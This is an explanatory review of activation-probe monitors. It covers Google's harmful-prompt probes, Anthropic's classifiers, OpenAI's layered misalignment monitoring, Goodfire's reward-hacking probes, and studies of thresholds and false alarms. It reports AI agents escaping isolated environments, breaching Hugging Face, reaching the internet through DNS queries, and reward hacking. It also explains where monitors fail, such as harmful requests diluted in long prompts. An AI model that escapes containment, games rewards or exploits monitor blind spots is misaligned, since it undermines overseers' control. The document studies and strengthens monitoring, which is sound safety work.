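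An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise. In Google's version, a small neural network first turns each state $h_j$ into a new vector $y_j$. Each of the probe's heads has a vector $q$ that sets a token's weight and a vector $v$ that sets its score:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{\text{heads}} \frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

The main probe that McKenzie and colleagues built for high-stakes conversations is a simpler relative of this one, with a single head.

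MultiMax, one of the new designs, replaces the weighted average with the highest token score for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{\text{heads}} \max_j\,(v\cdot y_j)$$

An invented example shows why averages fail on long prompts. Suppose a probe with one head scores each harmful token 6 and every other token −1, and raises an alarm when its output is above 0. The same 20-token harmful passage appears in a 100-token prompt and in a 900,000-token prompt. In the attention probe, $q\cdot y_j$ is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for the others, so each harmful token has about 148 times the weight of a harmless one.

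| Rule | Score, 100-token prompt | Score, 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 5.82 | −0.98 |
| Moving average | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| MultiMax | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The mean no longer flags the prompt once it reaches 140 tokens. The attention probe flags it up to about 17,800 tokens, beyond which the harmless tokens together outweigh the harmful ones, even though each harmless token has a small weight.

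Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens then triggers a false alarm 0.01 percent of the time, but one of 900,000 tokens does so 59 percent of the time. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds using only short prompts, so that step did not correct for the higher chance of a false alarm on long ones.

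They eventually selected a compromise, which takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten successive tokens and keeps the highest:

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \sum_{\text{heads}} \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

In the example, the 20-token passage fills at least one whole window and still scores 6. If a single stray token scores 6 and the other nine in its window score −1, the window scores −0.3 when all ten have equal weight, so it doesn't trigger an alarm. If the stray token has 148 times the weight of its neighbours, the window scores 5.6, and averaging no longer prevents the alarm.

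### Error rates on short and long prompts

The researchers made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Harmful requests were placed at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. Each one stayed in one piece, which makes it easier to detect with a rule that looks for a concentrated passage. An attacker could instead spread a request across a long document.

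The table shows results for some of the probes and for two Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. "False alarms" here means alarms on ordinary prompts, not on harmless security questions.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
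| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
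| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The first four rows follow the pattern of the example. Both averaging probes missed most long attacks, while both rules that take a maximum caught nearly all of them but raised more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long prompts, but in their results it raised none on harmless long prompts and missed 88 percent of attacks.

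Dilution is probably only part of the difficulty. Flash Lite, which does not average token scores, also missed more than half of the long attacks, so finding a short request in a very long text can be hard even for a language model. But changing the aggregation rule cut the misses from 88 or 99 percent to a few percent without any long training prompts, which suggests that the hidden states still contained the information needed to detect the attacks.

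Small design choices could greatly increase false alarms on long prompts. When the researchers trained a probe with the attention formula and then replaced the average with a maximum at test time, its false-alarm rate was 44 percent on long prompts and 1.9 percent on short ones. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads had rates of 82 percent and 1.1 percent. An operator who tested these designs only on short prompts would have missed the problem.

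The selected probe was less reliable on conversations, missing 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14 percent for Flash. However, it raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions. Its false-alarm rate was 6.7 percent on short prompts and 11.5 percent on conversations, compared with 14.1 and 19.7 percent for Flash. The false-alarm rates on conversations are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, in which case the difference between the two monitors would be five conversations.

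Kramár and colleagues' results contradict their claim that one version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models. That version has a weighted error of 2.50 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Flash and 2.21 percent for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only Flash Lite did worse than the best probes. The comparison also favoured the probes, because the researchers tuned the probes' thresholds to minimise the weighted error, whereas the language models just returned a verdict. It is fair to say that the probes are comparable to the language models at a tiny fraction of the cost, and the researchers say much the same elsewhere.

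### What the weighted error measures

The weighted error combines nine error rates. The published formula gives false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Google gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts because attacks are rare.

However, recalculating the published totals from the individual error rates gives a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With the stated weights, Flash would have an error of about 3.1 percent and the selected probe about 4.2 percent, so the gap between them would grow from 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. The two linear probes would swap ranks, with about 12.3 percent for the mean and 8.5 percent for the moving average. For an operator who cares more about missed attacks, the separate error rates are therefore a better guide than the ranking.

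The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation prompts. This reduced weighted error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. Using the best design instead of the mean linear probe reduced it by 3.9 points, from 6.4 to 2.5 percent for a typical starting point.

They also used AlphaEvolve to search for better designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at rules similar to MultiMax, which it had not been given. Its best design had a weighted error of 2.53 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's 2.64 percent. Some of the apparent progress during the search came from lucky starting points. A design chosen from thousands needs a test on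 new data, and here the improvement on the test prompts was smaller than the search had suggested.

### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

A cascade lets the cheap probe decide the clear cases and sends the rest to a language model. With $s$ for the probe's score and two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the rule is

$$
\text{verdict} =
\begin{cases}
\text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1\\
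\text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\
\text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

Unlike the median rule in McKenzie and colleagues' cascade, fixed thresholds can still pick out the uncertain prompts when harmful ones are rare.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. When the probe passed 8 percent of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Sending Flash 8 percent of prompts, if they were of average length, would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all, so the larger saving probably depends on sending fewer prompts or mainly short ones.

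The combination can do better than either part alone because the two make different mistakes. Flash raised twice as many false alarms as the probe on short security questions, while the probe missed nearly twice as many attacks as Flash in conversations. Past a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, because Flash's answer then replaced the probe's on prompts where the probe was more often right. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's written reasoning.

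These gains are uncertain. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers plotted the cascade's results by trying different thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity, but it makes the best point on the curve look slightly better than it should. None of these combinations solves the problem of determined attackers, discussed in the section on bypassing monitors.

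### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic's work grew out of its constitutional classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from written rules about what a model may and may not help with. Its 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* describes classifiers that reuse the hidden states of the model they protect instead of processing the conversation again. The moving-average probe comes from that work. Kramár and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers also built a cascade that kept most of a language-model classifier's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe.

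The moving average was meant to help with long prompts, and in Google's test it caught nearly all the long attacks. It also raised false alarms on 75 percent of harmless security conversations, compared with 8 percent for the mean. These results come from Google's probe, data and threshold, and Anthropic's classifiers may behave differently.

A second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), uses probes on the states of every layer, which Google's study did not test. Suresh and colleagues had found that extra layers helped only slightly in detecting false answers, but Min and colleagues' measurements suggested that jailbreaks may leave traces at different depths. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) discusses Anthropic's and Google's papers together and concludes that pairing probes with classifiers can reduce both cost and errors. It adds that without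 a probe, a monitor as capable as the model itself could double the cost of running the service.

Booth reports in the *TIME* article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails that flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

### OpenAI's screening of its own agents

Google uses probes to look for users with bad intentions, while OpenAI uses them to look for misbehaviour by the model, such as deception or unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four layers, followed by a human response. Activation probes form "Layer 0", the least resource-intensive layer.

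According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*, the probes pass suspicious activity to a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that in sensitive cases, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before the system decides whether to alert a person.

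OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts more false alarms in return. Google chooses weights that favor fewer false alarms, even if the probes miss more cases. The difference makes sense because a false alarm at OpenAI's first layer uses some extra computation, while one from a probe acting alone in Gemini could affect a customer who did nothing wrong.

OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample is better for checking the probes than for catching individual incidents, because a single serious incident that the probes missed would probably not be in it. If the probes miss 100 incidents of a new kind, the sample will contain about five. The chance that it contains at least one is 51 percent after 14 missed incidents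 and 95 percent after 59, and the reviewer must still recognise the incident.

OpenAI sends some of its most sensitive activity directly to the more expensive language-model reviewer, without using the probes to select cases. This activity includes frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models by trial and error, and all internal traffic from its coding agent Codex. NDTV Profit gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason, though the exact reason is uncertain.

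OpenAI has published two indications of how well the whole system works. One is a replay of the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack began during evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. In the replay, the current system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI points out that no independent party has published a validation of this test. OpenAI had strengthened the system after the attack, so the replay cannot show how it would handle a different attack.

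The other case was a real incident. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, using DNS queries, which computers send to look up internet addresses. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The incident is weak evidence for the probes because it happened in a training run. If the exemption for frontier training already applied in September, the probes may have played no part in the detection.

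### An internal signal for reward hacking

The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for a narrower kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking, in which an agent obtains a good score without doing the task as intended. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026), Goodfire measured this behaviour in three open models, including Kimi K3, on three common agent tests. It classified 50 to 96 percent of attempts as reward hacking, depending on the model and the test.

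That range depends on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory against instructions, recognising that a task is a test, and reasoning about hidden checks. An agent could do either of the last two and still solve the problem honestly, so a probe trained on such labels might raise false alarms.

The underlying signal is a single direction in the space of hidden states. Goodfire found it by taking simple artificial coding examples and subtracting one average from another:

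$$v = \mu_{\text{hacking}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}$$

The score $v\cdot h$ is high when a state $h$ points the same way as that difference. To check what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One passage describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests, and another describes a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither passage involves a coding task, so the direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general rather than an accident of the artificial examples.

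The same check suggests a possible source of false alarms. Both passages are about cheating, but a model that reads them isn't cheating. An agent reviewing another program for signs of reward hacking might also activate the direction strongly. A useful test would compare agents that cheat with honest agents that discuss or prevent cheating.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that a language model misses when monitoring the agent's written reasoning, and that they work well outside their training data. These are the company's own findings about technology it develops. Goodfire proposes using the probes during training, where an alarm could pause a run or lead engineers to an impossible task that encourages models to cheat. Even a moderately accurate probe could find faulty tasks, because engineers can combine alarms from many attempts at the same task. They cannot do this when deciding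 whether to stop a single agent in operation.

### Extracting hidden states without slowing the service

All these monitors need hidden states from software designed to produce text as fast as possible. The graphics processor, or GPU, computes the states, while the programs that store and analyse them usually run on the computer's main processor. If the GPU pauses while each state is copied to the main processor, every user gets their text later.

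DMI-Lib, software by Yu and colleagues, moves hidden states off the GPU in two steps. First, a small instruction inside the model quickly copies a state to a reserved area of GPU memory, and the model continues. Another program then moves the copies to the main processor in the background. The reserved area is a ring buffer, which reuses its oldest space once the background program has emptied it. The opening section gives DMI-Lib's slowdowns for one hidden state per layer.

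Serving software often records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it for each token, which is faster than issuing them one by one. An ordinary monitoring hook, written in Python, interrupts that sequence and can force the software back to a slower method. DMI-Lib's copying instruction is itself a GPU operation, so the software can record and replay it with the others.

In tests, DMI-Lib slowed batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8 percent and slowed a live service under moderate load by about 6 percent on average. Other tools that offer similar access added 2 to 15 times as much delay.

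The connection to the main processor still limits how much a monitor can export. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the states of all 32 layers come to about 262 kilobytes per token, so a server that handles 10,000 tokens a second would produce 2.6 gigabytes a second. If the buffer fills faster than the background program can empty it, the operator must either slow the model or skip some requests, and DMI-Lib supports both. Skipping is acceptable for research, but in a safety monitor it would leave conversations unchecked when the service is busiest.

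Attention patterns are harder to capture than states in the residual stream. Fast attention software computes attention patterns in pieces and never stores them whole, so DMI-Lib can't capture them there without changes to that software. This is an obstacle for detectors that rely on them, such as LLMScan. Capturing residual stream states left the model's output identical to the last bit, although some other capture points introduced small numerical differences.

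Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a similar design for a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted one layer's states for 3 billion tokens as research data. The model is divided among eight GPUs, each of which does only part of the calculation. The engineers captured the states just after the GPUs had combined their results, so they didn't need a separate step to assemble complete states.

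Goodfire's system processed 14,000 tokens a second on one group of eight GPUs. Ten groups could finish the job in about six hours, compared with nearly a week for a simpler method on the same hardware. The compressed output took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Large-scale extraction is therefore practical, but Goodfire doesn't compare this speed with the same server's speed without extraction, so these figures don't establish how much it slows a service. The engineers processed only existing text and left out support for recorded GPU sequences, which matter most when a model generates new text one token at a time.

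Matching each hidden state to its request takes further work. To keep the GPUs busy, serving software joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and splits long prompts into chunks that it processes at different times. Goodfire stores a small record with each batch so that it can later match every state to the right text and position. In a live monitor, a mistake at this step could attribute an alarm to the wrong user.

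A monitor that needs only a score can avoid most of the export. If the probe runs on the GPU, it can send 4 bytes per token instead of 8,192 for a single layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the server in the example above would export 40 kilobytes of scores a second. The probe doesn't have to start again with each new token or chunk either. MultiMax needs to remember only the highest score so far for each head. An attention probe can keep two running sums,

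$$N_j = N_{j-1} + e^{q\cdot y_j}(v\cdot y_j), \qquad D_j = D_{j-1} + e^{q\cdot y_j}$$

and divide $N_j$ by $D_j$ whenever it needs a score. Kramár and colleagues likewise point out that an attention probe does not have to recompute its weights for the whole text at every step.

### Scores instead of manifold images

As described by their developers and the press, none of the deployed monitors covered here uses a manifold image or measures distance from a learned surface of normal states. Google's probes reduce a prompt to one number, OpenAI's probes select which cases go to the next layer, and Goodfire's signal is a direction.

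Computation is unlikely to be the reason, since placing a state on a fixed PCA plot takes only twice as many multiplications as scoring it with a linear probe. But a person cannot watch a plot for every conversation on a busy service, and a program that decides what happens next needs a threshold, which can be applied directly to a single score. A picture could be more useful at the end of OpenAI's process, where a person examines the few remaining cases, but that person also has the transcript and the agent's actions, which are easier to check than a point's position on a plot.

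## Audits of alarm thresholds, false alarms and numerical noise

A monitor that raises a false alarm on 5 percent of checks may sound usable, but an agent can go through many checks during one task. If each check of a harmless task has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.05$, this gives 40 percent after ten checks and 64 percent after twenty. To keep the rate per task at 5 percent over ten checks, the rate per check would have to be about 0.5 percent.

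Checks on the same task are rarely independent, since one odd feature of the task can raise every score. If a task gets ten checks, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5 percent, if the checks always agree, to 50 percent, if no two false alarms fall on the same task. Operators therefore have to measure the rate per task directly. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting had average false-alarm rates of 12.5 to 15.7 percent in its backdoor tests. If its errors were independent, it would interrupt 74 to 82 percent of harmless ten-request conversations.

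### Rare harm among ordinary requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor detects 90 percent of the harmful ones. The number of useless alarms depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
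| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

At a 5 percent false alarm rate, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 1,670 hours to find the 90 harmful requests. A second monitor could check the flagged requests first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, about 2,500 false alarms and 81 correct ones would remain. Two real monitors are unlikely to do that well, because both may flag the same harmless request, such as a chemistry student's question about poisons.

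### The smallest calibration set

A low false-alarm rate is also hard to verify. Suppose an operator scores $m$ harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. None of those cases exceeds the threshold, but more than 5 percent of future harmless cases still might. To find the risk, let $t$ be the score that exactly 5 percent of all harmless cases exceed. The operator's threshold is too low only if every calibration case happened to score below $t$. Each case does so with probability 0.95, so the probability that all of them do is $0.95^m$. For 95 percent confidence, this must be no more than 0.05:

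$$0.95^m \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

The operator therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10 percent limit, 299 for 1 percent, and almost 30,000 for the 0.01 percent in the last row of the table.

These cases must be independent and come from the same population as the cases the monitor will score in use. Ten rewordings of one prompt are closer to one case than to ten. Meeting the minimum also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect harmful cases, because the highest of 59 harmless scores may be above most harmful ones. A larger set allows a lower threshold. Under the rule that Gao uses, the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm limit can be the second-highest score with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372.

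Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting calibrates its threshold on 200 examples and lets 20 of them exceed it. By the same rule, those examples would support a 10 percent limit on the false-alarm rate only if at most 12 exceeded the threshold. Allowing 20 aims for a rate of 10 percent on average across calibration sets, but doesn't ensure that the threshold from any one set stays within that limit.

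### An audit of four monitors

Gao applied this rule to monitors for four tasks and asked which of three levels of claim each result could support. "Representation accessibility" means that a probe ranks unseen cases well. "Restricted predictive value" also requires the hidden states to improve on a monitor that uses only the visible text. "Alarm-policy validity" requires a threshold fixed in advance, enough bad cases to test it, an actual false-alarm rate within the limit, and a minimum detection rate, which Gao set at 80 percent.

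| What the monitor had to predict | Harmless calibration cases | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a conversation is high-stakes | 69 | Restricted predictive value |
| Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 372 | Restricted predictive value |
| Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output (AgentDojo) | 100 | Representation accessibility |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | Representation accessibility |

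None of them reached alarm-policy validity. The next table compares text alone with a combination of text and hidden states, using thresholds that Gao fixed before looking at the test scores. The actual false-alarm rates are in brackets.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | Detection at 5% limit | Detection at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, text | 0.940 | 37.7% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes, text and hidden states | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
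| Refusal, text | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| Refusal, text and hidden states | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo, text and hidden states | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |

Hidden states clearly helped in the first two tasks. At the 5 percent limit, they raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes conversations (95 percent interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). Some of the refusal requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points on the 762 that did not. The larger gain was over a weaker text monitor, which used only the wording of the conversations, while the text monitor for refusals also used three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Both gains are over particular text monitors, so they don't contradict the information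 ceiling.

The high-stakes monitor could probably do better than the table suggests. With only 69 calibration cases, its threshold for the 5 percent false-alarm limit had to be the highest harmless score, and it raised false alarms on 0.7 percent of test cases. The threshold for the 10 percent limit caught 74 percent of high-stakes conversations at an actual false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent. A threshold with an actual rate of 5 percent would have caught at least that many, so the small calibration set lowered detection by at least ten percentage points.

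### A high AUROC with no detections

Gao's audit includes a test on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which a tool's output contains a malicious instruction. The monitor uses the agent's hidden states after the agent has processed that output and before its next action. A secondary version, which averages the states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5 percent limit it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction.

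The AUROC ranks single attempts, while the detection rate applies to whole cases. Gao ran each case ten times because a system that retries its tasks can raise a false alarm on any attempt. He leaves this result out of a chart because combining the two figures would be misleading, yet he puts them side by side in the abstract. Counting by case also makes the threshold strict. For each of the 100 calibration cases, he took the highest score of any safe attempt, then set the threshold at the second-highest of those 100 scores.

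The mismatch doesn't affect the main AgentDojo monitors, whose AUROCs of about 0.80 apply to whole cases, but they still detected at most 2 of the 38 cases at the 5 percent limit. When Gao used only one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 and the combined monitor caught 2 of 14. The number of attempts matters, but detection was poor either way. The sample of 38 was also two cases short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. Detecting none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9 percent.

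At the 10 percent limit, the hidden-state monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7 percent. If the calibration and test cases came from the same population, a result that high would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the threshold evidently did not work as intended on the test tasks. False alarms were also more common on some kinds of task. At the 5 percent limit, the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14 percent on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, compared with 2.7 percent overall.

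The browser agent's monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but its 23 harmless calibration cases were too few to support even a 10 percent limit on the false-alarm rate. In that case Gao's procedure sets no threshold, and the false-alarm rate is zero only because the monitor never raises an alarm.

Choosing a monitor by AUROC can lead to the wrong choice. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to focus on low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10 percent false-alarm limit rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent and false alarms fell. This example shows what can happen but does not justify recommending the method. Gao had already seen the test results when he retrained the monitor, and a similar attempt at the 5 percent limit reduced detection from 72 to 57 percent.

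### The same threshold on other prompts

Tsatsos (2026) found a similar problem in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes on XSTest, a collection of 450 prompts that contrasts harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same words. He then tested them on OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, depending on the model.

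Part of that drop may come from how Tsatsos set the threshold. It was stricter than the probe's default, which caught 59 to 81 percent of the same toxic prompts. A probe with an AUROC of about 0.9 would normally need a fairly lenient threshold to catch 90 percent of unfamiliar harmful prompts. The strict value suggests that he used the probe's scores on its own training examples, and such scores tend to be too extreme. If so, the result shows a problem with calibrating on training data as well as with reusing thresholds.

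The false-alarm rate also depended on the kind of harmless prompt. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 0 to 3 percent of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. An operator's overall false-alarm rate would therefore change with the mix of users. For example, if a probe flags 35 percent of dangerous-sounding prompts and 1 percent of the rest, its overall rate is 1.3 percent when dangerous-sounding prompts make up 1 percent of harmless traffic and 4.4 percent when they make up 10 percent.

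### Monitors after a model update

Operators may also quantize the model to save memory or fine-tune it for new tasks without changing the monitor. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests the effect of such changes on linear probes for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuning methods were LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

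| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The contrast is large, but most of the 2,520 tests repeat the same updates with different layers or training samples, and the main experiment includes only eight separate fine-tuning runs.

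The damage also depended on what the probe detects. Across all updates, 57 percent of the tests on probes for personal information showed a loss of at least 0.05, compared with 8 percent for probes that separate harmful requests from harmless lookalikes. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may have disturbed the states that those probes use.

AUROC understates the practical loss. For high-stakes conversations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but detection at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. The 12-point drop applies if the operator resets the threshold after the update to keep the false-alarm rate at 1 percent. An operator who kept the old threshold could also see a different false-alarm rate.

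Tsatsos reports better results for a larger change, applying probes trained on four base models to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from the average safe state to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

Geometry helps explain why the old probes still worked. If the two groups were round clouds of equal spread, and rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only cause of loss, an old probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, or 87 percent at 30 degrees. The probes kept 88 to 98 percent on the reasoning models. Movement at right angles to a probe's weights doesn't affect its score, so the angle between two models' directions is a poor guide to whether a monitor still works.

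Duan's probes for harmful lookalikes also used XSTest and were his most stable, which fits Tsatsos's result. But Bakker and Louizos (2026) followed Duan's setup in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, and their standard probes on XSTest lost 0.048 to 0.098 AUROC after fine-tuning on refusals. Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B, and it is unclear why their results differ. An operator can't assume that a harmfulness probe will stay accurate after the model is updated.

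### Repairs for outdated monitors

Bakker and Louizos propose a geometric remedy. They describe each state by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors, and train the probe on those angles:

$$r(h) = \big[\angle(h,a_1),\ \angle(h,a_2),\ \ldots,\ \angle(h,a_k)\big]$$

These probes lost at most 0.042 after fine-tuning, and at most 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B, when they used states from six layers joined into one long vector. They lost more than standard probes on Qwen2.5-7B when they used one layer at a time. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from combining layers, and the standard probes in the comparison used only one layer each.

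The probes did about as well or better when Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' states from the old model. This is evidence against the idea that angles help because they stay the same when an update rotates all the states together, since they stay the same only if the anchors' states rotate too.

Anchors also make it possible to move a probe to a different model, because every model can process the same examples. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded chance. Detection rates fell more. In one task, predicting whether a model would judge its own answer to be safe, transfer lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890 and its detection rate at a 10 percent false-alarm rate from 99.5 to 76 percent.

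Duan's repair keeps the old probe and translates the new states for it. He runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix $A$ so that

$$A\,h_{\text{new}} \approx h_{\text{old}}$$

The old probe then scores $A\,h_{\text{new}}$. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 outdated probes by Duan's criterion. The criterion is lenient, since a probe could pass by recovering half of its lost AUROC or by exceeding 0.70, and most outdated probes in the main experiment never fell below 0.70. The scores are more convincing, with repaired probes for personal information reaching 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Retraining probes on the new states also recovered nearly all the loss, so the updates seem to have moved the information without erasing it.

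The translation requires states from the old model, so the operator must keep them. It restores the ranking of cases but does not certify a threshold, so the operator would still need a new set of at least 59 harmless cases for a 5 percent limit.

### Different batch sizes and number formats

Hidden states can differ even when the model and the prompt are the same. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each step rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when they process a different number of requests together, so other users' traffic can slightly alter a hidden state.

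Khatri (2026) measured the consequences in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*. He used batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 on three models, and compared the 32-bit format float32 with two 16-bit formats, float16 and the less precise bfloat16. He trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages. For a subset of the probes, he checked whether each one classified the same example the same way in two runs.

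| Position of the hidden state | Verdicts that changed | Where the generated tokens matched | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Generated token 5 | 0.9% | 0.12% | 3.7% |
| Generated token 10 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 7.5% |
| Generated token 20 | 2.8% | 0.15% | 12.9% |

At the prompt, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. The rate rose during decoding because the two runs began to produce different text. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first generated token in 2.1 percent of cases, and by token 20 the two runs' tokens differed in 25 percent. The choice of the next token changes more easily than a probe's verdict because two tokens often have almost the same score.

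The probes' labels describe the prompt, so the right answer stays the same even if the generated text changes. Whenever two verdicts disagree, one of them must be wrong. Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy, because about as many verdicts went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. At token 20, 2.8 percent of verdicts changed, but accuracy differed by an average of 0.31 percentage points and AUROC barely changed.

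A person investigating an alarm may therefore replay the conversation and get a different answer with no alarm. Khatri suggests using software whose results don't depend on batch size, or running the saved text through the model again under fixed settings. In float32, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts, but float32 takes twice the memory of 16-bit formats.

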